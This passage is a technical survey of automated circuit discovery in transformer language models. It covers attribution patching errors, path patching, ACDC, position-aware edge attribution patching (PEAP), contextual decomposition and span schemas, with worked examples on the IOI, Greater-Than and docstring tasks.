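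On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimate good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but bad for whole residual stream vectors. Normalisation partly explains the difference. Scaling a vector up doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient is zero in the direction of the existing stream, and the estimate misses any part of a patch that points that way. A single head's output is a small part of the stream and mostly points in other directions, but replacing the whole stream makes a large change in the direction the estimate misses. Nanda suggests holding the normalisation factor constant, which is reasonable only if the model doesn't use it to compute something.

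The softmax causes worse errors. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on one token, and a patch lowers that token's score by 10. The true weight falls to about 0.004. But the slope of the softmax at 0.99 is only 0.0099, so the linear estimate is a drop of 0.099, about a tenth of the real one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many such underestimates among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. They recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use the gradient only from there on. This adds less computation than two forward passes in total.

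They also found that the estimate can miss heads whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% makes it −1.98, and the estimated total falls to 0.02. To break up the cancellation, they recompute the estimate with one layer's gradient removed at a time and average the absolute values of the results. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

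Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$I(n)\approx\nabla m\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference. They divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. When it is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. The calculation takes about three times as long as a backward pass, and each component needs its own, so they propose to screen everything with the gradient, flag the unreliable scores and correct only those. By their definition, however, the reliability score already contains the correction, so selecting heads saves nothing on the basic version. It does save time on the more accurate one, which splits $\delta$ into several smaller steps. With five steps,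 the error on Llama-3.1-8B fell by up to 82%.

According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, so local repairs like those in *AtP* can't remove it. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their argument is about MLP neurons, though. For a query or key, the softmax is the next operation, and recomputing it exactly removed many of the misses in Pythia-12B.

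These estimates don't have to be exact if the search uses them only to decide what to patch. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the estimate and then actually patch them from the top down, which removes the false positives. False negatives are worse because they would otherwise go unnoticed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

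### Working backwards with path patching

Activation patching finds early heads, but not what they act on. Path patching answers this by changing a head's output only for one chosen receiver. Since the receiver reads a sum, the replacement is simple:

$$x_R\;\rightarrow\;x_R-h(x)+h(x')$$

Here $x_R$ is the vector that the receiver reads, $h(x)$ is the sending head's output on the original prompt, and $h(x')$ is its output on the other prompt. The other heads between sender and receiver keep their original outputs, and everything after the receiver runs as usual. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the change can also reach the receiver through MLPs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general formalism for claims about which paths matter.

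Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit this way, starting from the output. With the logits as the receiver, replacing any of the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) at END lowered the logit difference, and replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then traced the name movers' queries at END, because the values seemed only to copy names and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for the key at that position to contain much about the task. Four heads, the S-inhibition heads, strongly affected these queries.

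For the S-inhibition heads, the values at S2 mattered most. Four heads stood out there, two attending to the first "John" and two to the word after it. The second pair looked like induction heads, which rely on earlier heads for their keys, so the researchers patched the paths into the keys at S1+1 and found the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The search took a few sweeps over the heads, one for each receiver.

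At each step, a person chose which receiver, which of its three inputs and which position to follow. A program that cannot make these choices has to try every combination. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Each receiver has three inputs, which makes 28,512 connections before counting positions. Testing them all takes at least one forward pass per connection, which is slow even for a small model.

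With attribution patching, this again takes little compute. The method multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, and matrix multiplication does this for all pairs at once. When Nanda tried it on the IOI circuit, the strongest paths included some of the important connections. Head 8.6, for example, received input from induction and duplicate token heads through its values and affected the name movers through their queries. He calls the results messy and says he explored them less than he would have liked.

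### Backup and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers compensated. An ablation screen underestimates any head that has backups like these. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem with the name movers because it ablates nothing, but it gives low scores to backup heads that are inactive in the normal run.

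The remedy is to remove the known heads and screen again, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backups. They suspect that these heads exist because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. If so, newer models trained without dropout should have fewer backups. Nanda reports, from anecdotal evidence, that backups still occur in those models but less often.

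Negative heads are easier to handle. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they fall at the bottom of a list sorted from most to least helpful. Sorting by absolute value fixes this. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value before averaging over prompts, so that the effects of a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others don't cancel, but this also keeps noise from averaging out.

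A faithfulness test would not have revealed that these heads were missing. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of only thirteen heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete circuit's was off by 0.46. The gap between the small circuit and the full model appeared only when they ablated further heads in both, because the full model had backup heads that could compensate.

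### Metrics, prompts and cut-offs

The choice of metric can hide a patch's effect. Suppose the right answer has a log probability of −10 on the altered prompt and −0.1 on the original. A patch that recovers half the difference raises it to about −5. This is a large effect, but the probability rises only from 0.005% to 0.6%, compared with 90% on the original prompt. Nanda therefore advises against using probabilities, and prefers the logit difference when there are two competing answers.

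The logit difference can also mislead in a way that depends on position. For example, the landmarks in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum each take up four tokens. Patching from the first sentence into the second increases the "Paris" minus "Rome" score at the third and fourth tokens. Nanda guesses that the model recognises one landmark at its third token and the other at its fourth. If so, one patch adds the Eiffel Tower, while the other only erases the Colosseum. Both raise the score, so a program that pairs tokens by number would report two positions with the same apparent role.

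Patching can miss some heads because of the choice of prompts. Nanda's two IOI sentences differ only at the second mention of the giver. Everything before that word is identical, so the previous token heads produce the same output at S1+1 in both, and patching them there has no effect. The model may still need these heads, but finding them requires a partner prompt that changes the names at their first mention.

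The cut-off is also hard to choose. If 1% of irrelevant head-position pairs pass by chance, screening GPT-2 small yields about 23 false discoveries, nearly as many as there are heads in the IOI circuit. Raising the cut-off removes these but also real heads, and a behaviour spread thinly over hundreds of heads may have none that pass.

Comparing the chosen heads with random ones is a useful safeguard. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares each result with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, ablating five chosen heads cut accuracy on continuing sequences such as the days of the week by 38 percentage points. Ablating the random sets cut it by 21 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5, so the effect of the chosen heads was within one standard deviation of the random average.

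### Screening by attention pattern instead

*Spectral Probe-Circuits*, an earlier paper in Xu's series, picks out heads without using the logits and brings in ablation only as a final check. Its first step measures how much a head's output varies. Collect the head's output at one position over many prompts, stack the vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the outputs spread in different directions. The participation ratio is then

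$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

$\mathrm{PR}$ is 1 if the output always points the same way and grows as the output depends more on the prompt. The method adds up $\mathrm{PR}-1$ over the checkpoints saved during training and ranks the heads by the total.

As a model with 51 million parameters learned to recall a code word from earlier in a story, the ratio of four heads rose from about 2 to over 20. Ablating these heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four others in the same layer had no effect. But a varied output doesn't show what a head does, and in models with about a billion parameters, the top-ranked heads are mostly general-purpose ones from the first two layers.

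The second step therefore looks for six attention patterns, each defined by a target position: the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the token after that copy (induction), the first token, the current token itself, and a few tokens just before it. A head's selectivity for a pattern is its attention on the target position divided by its average attention on the other positions. The step assigns each head to the pattern with its highest selectivity, if that is at least 30×. A head needs at least 50× to count as part of the induction circuit and 100× for the previous-token circuit.

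These thresholds are less strict than they sound, and they depend on the length of the text. In the paper's 256-token sequences, a head reaches 50× with about 16% of its attention on the target. In a sixteen-token IOI sentence it would need 77%, and even 30× would take 67%. The name movers put an average of 59% on "Mary" and would fail both. (The paper's formula actually uses a fixed baseline of one over the number of other positions. This would cap the score at 255 here, but the paper reports scores above 20,000, so its code presumably uses measured attention.)

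In Pythia 410M, eleven heads passed the 50× threshold for induction, and only three of them were among the top 30 in the spectral ranking. Ablating all eleven reduced accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to zero, but these baselines are low. OLMo 1B got 20 of 2,000 sequences (1%) right before the ablation and one after it. The random controls were also unstable. In Pythia 1B, where the baseline was 4%, ablating one random set raised accuracy to 36%, and ablating others left it between 0.65% and 28%.

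The spectral step, which the paper describes as label-free, still requires somebody to specify the "task-relevant query position" at which it reads each head. The six patterns need no semantic labels, since a program can compute their targets from the order and identity of the tokens. But the patterns are fixed in advance, so a head that follows any other pattern goes unclassified.

For IOI, Xu looks for name movers by comparing attention on the indirect object with attention on the subject, and for S-inhibition heads by making roughly the reverse comparison. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each of three models when Xu ablated the heads that matched each pattern.

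| Pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different attention pattern mattered most in each model. Pythia has heads that attend to the indirect object as name movers should, but the model does better without them. So an attention pattern can suggest which heads to test but can't replace the test. The choice of metric also matters, since ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

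The patterns can also be learned instead of listed. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as images and trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches. They used 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. The trained model turns each pattern into a vector, and clustering the vectors groups the patterns without predefined categories.

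A classifier could predict from the patterns alone whether StarCoder2's next completion would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Removing heads identified using the classifier improved completions by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made performance collapse. Katzy and colleagues suggest using the method to choose heads for closer study. Choosing the prompts still requires labels, which come from a parser that finds comparable places in Java programs, such as a missing variable name or closing bracket. Parsers for ordinary prose are less reliable.

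## Scoring each position separately

The screens described so far rank heads, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections even with all token positions combined. An early search program combined the positions to save time, so its circuits show which heads matter but not at which positions. More recent methods treat each position separately and keep the search feasible by estimating most effects or by tracing contributions through the network.

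### Pruning with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the kind of backward search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output enters another component. It starts with every edge and works from the output back to the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces what the edge carries with its value on a counterfactual prompt, and runs the model again. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the graph that remains so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge being tested. ACDC removes the edge permanently if

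$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions and $\tau$ is a threshold that the user picks. With a threshold of 0.01, an edge goes if its removal raises the divergence from 0.020 to 0.025, and stays if the divergence rises to 0.040. Since each test looks only at the additional damage, many small losses can add up.

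In one test task, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. On IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, it kept nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed the negative name movers. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 added them, along with heads that aren't in the manual circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing them improves the score.

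In all these runs each head is a single node, so ACDC either keeps an edge at every token or removes it at every token. The algorithm doesn't require this. In one run on prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which the model should continue with "she", the graph had separate nodes for five tokens, which a person had to pick, and grouped the rest. The node for the layer 7 MLP at "is" had more incoming connections than any other, although "is" contains no information about gender by itself. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions on a task with longer prompts because splitting them would have made the experiments much slower.

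### A head with two jobs

That task was completing docstrings, the notes inside Python functions that describe their arguments. Suppose the first line of a function lists the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option. The docstring has a line for "param state", one for "param size", and a third that breaks off after "param". The next word should be "shape", because it follows "size" in the first line. A small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs can often do this.

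Researchers who traced the circuit by hand found that head 1.4 does two jobs. At the comma after "size" in the first line, it attends to "size" and copies it forward, like the previous token heads in the IOI circuit. Head 2.0 carries that copy from the comma to "shape", so the vector at "shape" contains the information that "size" came before it. At the final "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head and attends to "size" in the docstring, because that word followed the previous "param". The vector at the final "param" then contains the information that "size" was the last argument described. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match these two pieces of information and copy "shape" to the output.

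ACDC also found head 1.4. At a threshold of 0.095, it kept 34 of the model's 1,377 edges, compared with 37 in the manual circuit, and the two circuits share heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. But ACDC's graph has a single node for head 1.4, so it can't show that one of the head's outputs matters at a comma and the other at the final "param". Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could infer the two functions from ACDC's output at any level of detail they studied. The manual analysis could separate them because it patched each head at each token.

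Neither circuit reproduced the model well, so we shouldn't put too much confidence in their similar edge counts. The logit difference between the right argument and the best wrong one averaged 0.48 in the full model, −1.7 in ACDC's circuit and −1.6 in the manual one. At a lower threshold, ACDC kept 258 edges and the difference rose to 0.58.

Gibson worried that in rotary models a head's function might change with position. Head 1.4's function does change, though the change seems to depend more on the token than on its place in the text. In short test prompts, the head attended like an induction head from "param", but from a comma it attended mostly to the comma itself and nearby tokens.

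### The size of the search

Some arithmetic shows why keeping the positions apart is expensive. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a prompt of 15 tokens gives

$$144\times 15=2{,}160\ \text{head-position pairs.}$$

The first token can read only itself, the second can read two tokens, and so on up to the fifteenth. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 pairs of a receiving and a source position for each head, and

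$$144\times 120=17{,}280\ \text{head-specific links between positions.}$$

This count includes the links from a position to itself. Each link has a query edge, a key edge and a value edge, for a total of 51,840 edges.

The graph also has edges within each position, from earlier components to later ones. ACDC's graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges. Of these, 432 only join a head's query, key and value to the head itself, and the attention edges above replace them. The other 32,491 occur once at every position, which makes 487,365 edges for a 15-token prompt. With the attention edges, the full graph has about 539,000 edges. At ten milliseconds per forward pass, patching each edge once would take an hour and a half for a single prompt.

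Haklay and colleagues report similar sizes. Their slightly longer IOI prompts give an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The number of attention edges grows with the square of the text's length, so at 1,000 tokens GPT-2 small would have 216 million attention edges and 32 million others.

### Edge scores in PEAP

The method that Haklay and colleagues propose, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), avoids running the model once per edge. For two components at the same position, it uses edge attribution patching, the same gradient estimate that Nanda tried for paths between heads:

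$$g(u\to v)=(z_u^*-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v m$$

Here $z_u$ is the sender's output on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input.

This formula doesn't cover a head that reads from another position. For those edges, PEAP first calculates what the head would have written if just one of its ingredients had come from the counterfactual prompt. It then multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient at that output:

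$$g=\big(h_t^*-h_t\big)\cdot\nabla_{h_t}m$$

There are three versions of $h_t^*$, one for each kind of edge between a receiving position *t* and a source position *s*. Write $a_{t,r}=q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d$ for the head's score at each position *r*. The corrupted outputs are then

$$\text{value:}\quad h_t^*=W_O\Big(\sum_{r\neq s}A_{t,r}\,v_r+A_{t,s}\,v_s^*\Big)$$

$$\text{key:}\quad h_t^*=W_O\sum_{r\le t}\mathrm{softmax}_r\Big(a_{t,1},\dots,\tfrac{q_t\cdot k_s^*}{\sqrt d},\dots,a_{t,t}\Big)\,v_r$$

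$$\text{query:}\quad h_t^*=W_O\sum_{r\le t}\mathrm{softmax}_r\Big(a_{t,1},\dots,\tfrac{q_t^*\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d},\dots,a_{t,t}\Big)\,v_r$$

The value edge changes what the head copies from *s* but not the attention weights. The key and query edges change the score at *s* and recompute the softmax, so the weights at all other positions shift too.

For example, take again the name mover that puts 0.7 of its attention on "Mary", 0.2 on the first "John" and 0.1 elsewhere, and so adds 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 to the logit difference. Replacing the value at "Mary" with a neutral one removes 0.7 × 3, so the value edge scores −2.1. Now suppose the counterfactual key at "Mary" matches the query less well, so that its exponentiated score is a third of what it was. The weights become 0.44, 0.38 and 0.19, the head adds only 0.19, and the key edge scores about −1.3. (This ignores any effects through later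 heads.)

The query edge is less natural because a head has one query at each position and compares it with every key. Replacing the query therefore changes all the scores together, but PEAP changes only the score at *s*. Suppose a head attends equally to "Mary" and "John", and the counterfactual query raises both scores by 2. Replacing the query leaves both weights at 0.5, so it has no effect. But PEAP raises one score at a time, which shifts the weight on that name to 0.88. The two query edges then score about +2.3 and −2.3, so both would rank high.

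### From scores to a circuit

PEAP builds the circuit greedily, because the edges with the largest scores often don't form a connected path from the input to the output. It starts with only the logits at the last position. At each step, it considers the edges that lead into a component already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with the component at its other end if that is new. Once it has added the number of edges the user asked for, it deletes any component that has no path back to the token embeddings.

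The graph includes the attention edges, so a path can cross from one token to another. In the IOI circuit, for example, a path could run from the logits to a name mover at END, then to an S-inhibition head at END, an induction head at S2 and finally a previous token head at S1+1.

The drawback is that PEAP can't add an edge until the circuit includes the component it leads into. If an edge with a score of 10 leads into a head whose only useful outgoing edge scores 0.5, PEAP has to add the weak edge first. If the circuit is small, PEAP may never add the strong one.

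### What merging positions hides

A method that ignores positions has to combine an edge's scores across tokens before deciding whether to keep it. Haklay and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong.

Effects with opposite signs can cancel when they are summed across positions. Suppose one edge scores +10 at S2 and −9 at END, and another scores +2 at S2 and 0 elsewhere. The totals are 1 and 2, so the second edge ranks higher, even though the first has a much larger effect at both positions. A search that keeps only high totals would miss the first edge.

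Small effects can also add up. An edge that scores 8 at one position gets a total of 8, while one that scores 1 at each of 15 positions gets 15. The second edge ranks higher, and the circuit then includes it at all 15 positions.

To see how often this happens, they scored the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI and ranked them by different rules. The baseline rule adds up absolute scores over all positions and prompts, so nothing can cancel. They measured cancellation by comparing the baseline with a rule that adds the signed scores within each prompt before taking absolute values, and overestimation by comparing it with a rule that uses only the largest absolute score in each prompt. As a control, they kept the rule the same and ranked the edges on three different subsets of the prompts. The table shows the share of top-ranked edges that differed in each comparison.

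| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The top 1% contains about 325 edges, so roughly 55 of them depend on the choice of rule. The order within the top 1% also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in the cancellation comparison versus 0.985 for the control.

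These effects are substantial, but more than four-fifths of the top edges stayed the same. The comparison also doesn't show which ranking is better. Taking the largest score in each prompt is only another way to summarize the scores, and it may underrate an edge that has modest effects at many positions. Settling this requires building the circuits and testing them.

### The Greater-Than test

Haklay and colleagues first tested PEAP on Greater-Than, where the prompts are trivial to align. They all have the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", with the same number of tokens, and each position has the same role in every prompt. The counterfactual changes the first year to 1701, so that nearly every two-digit ending is valid. The metric is the probability of valid endings minus the probability of invalid ones. They used 500 prompts to find the circuit and another 500 to evaluate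 it, keeping only prompts that GPT-2 small completed correctly.

They measured faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the full model's, $m(C)/m(N)$. If the model scores 0.80 and the circuit 0.72, soft faithfulness is 0.9. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model predict the same token. They prefer the hard measure because it concerns what the model outputs. On this task, it is stricter than the behaviour requires. If the model answers "45" after 1741 and the circuit answers "47", both are right, but the prompt counts as a failure.

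PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as position-blind circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. The same arithmetic as before gives about 424,000 edges for the full graph on these twelve-token prompts.

Some of this saving comes from how edges are counted. A position-blind circuit has to include an edge at all twelve positions, even if only one matters, and an attention edge at all 78 pairs of positions. Counted by position, ACDC's 68 edges for this task would become roughly 800 or more, so PEAP could produce a much smaller circuit even if it had found nothing new. The smaller circuit is still a better explanation, because it remains faithful after the researchers ablate the unneeded copies, and it shows where each part acts.

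The result also held beyond this template. With schemas, which divide prompts of different lengths into matching spans, positional circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Greater-Than doesn't work on Llama-3-8B because the tokenizer splits 1741 into "174" and "1". A prompt that ends in "17" therefore has no natural two-digit completion, and the model's accuracy is zero.

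### Contextual decomposition

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou et al., 2024) scores head-position pairs without gradients. Its method, CD-T, splits every activation into a relevant part $\beta$ and an irrelevant part $\gamma$ that add up to the original. For a source head at a given position, $\beta$ starts as the head's output minus its mean over counterfactual prompts, and $\gamma$ starts as that mean. CD-T then carries both parts through the network and measures how much of a later component's activation is relevant.

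A linear layer transforms each part separately and divides its bias term in proportion to their sizes. If $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 6 and the layer only adds 4, the results are 3 and 9. For an attention head, the rules are

$$\beta_{\text{score}}=\frac{\beta_q\cdot\beta_k}{\sqrt d},\qquad \beta_{\text{weight}}=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}),\qquad \beta_{\text{out}}=\beta_{\text{weight}}\,\beta_v$$

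and $\gamma$ receives whatever is left. To rank the sources for a set of target heads *T*, CD-T adds up the relative size of the relevant part at each target:

$$R(s,T)=\sum_{j\in T}\frac{\lVert\beta_j\rVert_1}{\lVert\gamma_j\rVert_1}$$

The search starts with the model's output as the target, and for that target it uses the task metric instead of this ratio. It picks the most relevant heads, prunes those that don't help, makes the remaining heads the new targets, and repeats.

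Hsu and colleagues stress that the equations involve no approximation. The two parts do always add up to the true activation, but how to split it between them is a choice. The attention rules make an odd one, counting a product as relevant only if both factors are. An S-inhibition head writes at END, so its output changes the name mover's query there but not the key at "Mary". The resulting change in the product of query and key therefore goes into $\gamma$, although S-inhibition heads work mainly through this change. $\beta$ keeps only what the name mover would copy from END itself.

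The softmax has a similar problem. If a source affects only the values, all the relevant scores are zero and the softmax spreads the relevant weight evenly. At the end of a 15-token prompt, each token gets a weight of 1/15, or 0.07, even if the head puts 0.59 of its attention on one of them. Since CD-T only ranks heads, this may not matter much if it shrinks all the relevant parts alike, but it would matter for comparing a head that attends sharply with one that attends broadly.

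CD-T's rankings agree well with the manual circuits, with an average ROC AUC of 97% over IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it, so random ranking would score 50% on average. CD-T ran in seconds, while ACDC often took hours. CD-T was also better at finding negative and backup heads, partly because $R$ measures size and ignores sign.

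However, these comparisons used scores for whole heads rather than head-position pairs, because the position-blind baseline couldn't split heads by position and ACDC would have taken too long. Scoring one source takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so splitting the heads over 15 positions makes each sweep take about 15 times as much. That is still far less than testing half a million edges would take.

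The position-level evidence comes mainly from IOI, where the most faithful CD-T circuit consisted of about nine head-position pairs, or 0.4% of the total. For Greater-Than and docstrings, the most faithful circuits consisted of whole heads. The docstring circuit includes head 1.4 but, like ACDC's, does not specify positions. It also leaves out head 2.0, which carries the first of head 1.4's two outputs to "shape".

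Hsu and colleagues also compared the IOI circuit with the manual one position by position. They chose which tokens to look at partly from Wang and colleagues' analysis, instead of letting the algorithm run on its own.

| Position | Heads that CD-T ranked high | Differences from the manual circuit |
|---|---|---|
| END, affecting the output | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | Includes only some of the backup heads |
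| END, affecting the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | Misses 8.6, and several other heads looked relevant |
| S2, affecting the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 5.10, 3.0 | Misses 6.9 and adds 5.10 |
| S1+1, affecting the induction heads | 4.11, 2.2 | Several unexplained heads also ranked high |

At S2, duplicate token head 3.0 scored so high that it obscured the other two, 0.1 and 0.10. The agreement is still impressive, but people had already chosen S2 and S1+1 for the search, so it doesn't show that CD-T would have picked those positions out of fifteen.

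### Limits of the linear estimate

PEAP and the earlier AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, both use gradients to compute scores. AtP\* scores each component at each position, but Haklay and colleagues note that its developers didn't use these scores to build positional circuits. AtP\* scores a key as a single node, combining its effects on all the later positions that attend to it, while PEAP has a separate edge for each of those positions.

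PEAP recomputes the softmax for its attention edges, but in other places it relies on a gradient through the softmax. For example, the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query lies within one position, so PEAP scores it with the gradient at the query, which passes through the name mover's softmax. For any patched edge, the gradient also passes through the softmax of each later head between that edge and the output.

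A head that splits its attention between two tokens shows how large the error can be. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by *g*, the first token's attention weight is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The table compares the true change in this weight with the linear estimate for patches of different sizes.

| Score gap before | Change in the gap | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
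| 0 | −0.5 | −0.122 | −0.125 |
| 0 | −4 | −0.482 | −1.000 |
| 2 | −4 | −0.762 | −0.420 |
| 4 | −4 | −0.482 | −0.071 |
| 4 | −8 | −0.964 | −0.141 |

The estimate is nearly right for a small patch, but for a large one its accuracy depends heavily on the head's attention before the patch. If the head splits its attention evenly, the estimate is twice the true effect, which would make the attention weight negative. If the head's attention is already concentrated on one position, the estimate is about a seventh of the true effect.

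This would bias the search against inputs to sharply focused heads, such as previous token head 4.11. The name movers are much less at risk of this bias because their attention on "Mary" averages 0.59.

A common remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the original and counterfactual activations. In the fourth row of the table, averaging over five evenly spaced points raises the estimate from 0.071 to 0.482, which matches the true change to three decimal places. Using more points takes more computation. Hsu and colleagues left this version out of their comparison because earlier work had found it performs about as well as the plain estimate on these three tasks. The plain estimate's errors may therefore often be too small, or too similar across edges, to change which edges a search selects. Neither that finding nor the faithfulness of PEAP's finished circuits shows how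 accurate the individual edge scores are.

More accurate estimates wouldn't help with redundant inputs. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output:

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Normally both heads write 1, so *y* is 1. Removing either head alone leaves *y* at 1, but removing both makes it 0. A gradient method scores both heads at zero and misses them, even though each score correctly predicts the effect of removing that head alone. ACDC does slightly better because it prunes one edge at a time. Once it removes the first head, the second becomes necessary, so it keeps whichever head it tests last.

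## Matching positions across prompts

PEAP scores every edge at every token within a single prompt. To explain a behaviour rather than a single answer, researchers average these scores over hundreds of prompts, but position 10 in one prompt may be unrelated to position 10 in another. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the tenth token is the second "John". In another IOI sentence, "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", the tenth token is a comma and the repeated name is the thirteenth.

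Suppose an edge into an induction head scores 2 at the repeated name and 0 everywhere else, and the repeated name is at position 10 in one prompt and position 13 in the other. Averaging the scores by token number gives 1 at each of these positions, so one strong effect looks like two weak ones. To avoid this, the search must match the second "John" in one prompt to the second "Michael" in the other. The usual way is to label both names with their shared role, which reintroduces the labels that position scoring seemed to make unnecessary.

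### Templates and named roles

The easiest solution is to write every prompt from one template with a fixed number of tokens, as in Greater-Than. Averaging by token number then works, but the circuit may hold only for that template. Haklay and colleagues note that earlier automatic methods could in principle have distinguished positions, but their developers tried them only on fixed-length, single-template datasets or on a few examples.

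For IOI, Wang and colleagues matched only their five named positions across templates, which was enough to find a faithful circuit. But a search restricted to those five positions can't find a head that matters at "gave", and someone has to know which five to pick.

### Schemas

A schema extends this idea to the whole prompt. It is an ordered list of spans that together cover every token, and a span can contain any number of tokens. The hand-made schema for IOI keeps the five roles and adds spans for the rest, such as "to the store," and "gave a drink".

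The method then builds an abstract graph in which each span counts as one position. An edge in this graph runs from a component *u* in span $s_1$ to a component *v* in span $s_2$. In a particular prompt *x*, it stands for all the token-level edges between those spans:

$$f_x(u_{s_1}\to v_{s_2})=\{\,u_i\to v_j \;:\; i\in s_1,\ j\in s_2\,\}$$

Its score is the sum of the token-level scores $g_x$, averaged over the dataset *D*:

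$$g(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_x(e)}g_x(e')$$

"The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" has 12 tokens. Replacing "war" with "Black Plague" makes it 13 if the name takes two tokens. Real Greater-Than prompts are all the same length, unlike these two. A schema can give the event one span and every other token its own, so both prompts have 12 spans. The table shows two value edges of one head, with invented scores.

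| Edge | "war" | "Black Plague" | Schema score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "41" to the last token | 0.8 (token 8 to 12) | 0.6 (token 9 to 13) | 0.7 |
| Event to the last token | 0.3 (token 2 to 12) | 0.1 + 0.4 (tokens 2 and 3 to 13) | 0.4 |

Averaging by token number would have paired the edge from "41" to the last token with one from "17" to "year".

The search then builds a circuit in the abstract graph with PEAP's greedy algorithm. To test the circuit, the method translates each abstract edge back into token edges. If the circuit includes the edge from the event to the last token, that edge becomes one token edge in the first prompt and two in the second. Circuit size therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and Haklay and colleagues report the average.

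Summing within a span can bring back the cancellation that position scoring removed. If "Black" scored −0.4 and "Plague" +0.5, the event would get only 0.1 for that prompt, even though both tokens matter. Summing can also inflate the scores of edges between long spans. "To the store," has four tokens and "gave a drink" has three, so one abstract edge between them covers twelve token edges. If each scores 0.1, the total is 1.2, more than a single edge that scores 1. The average over prompts also keeps the signs, so an edge that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half may score near zero.

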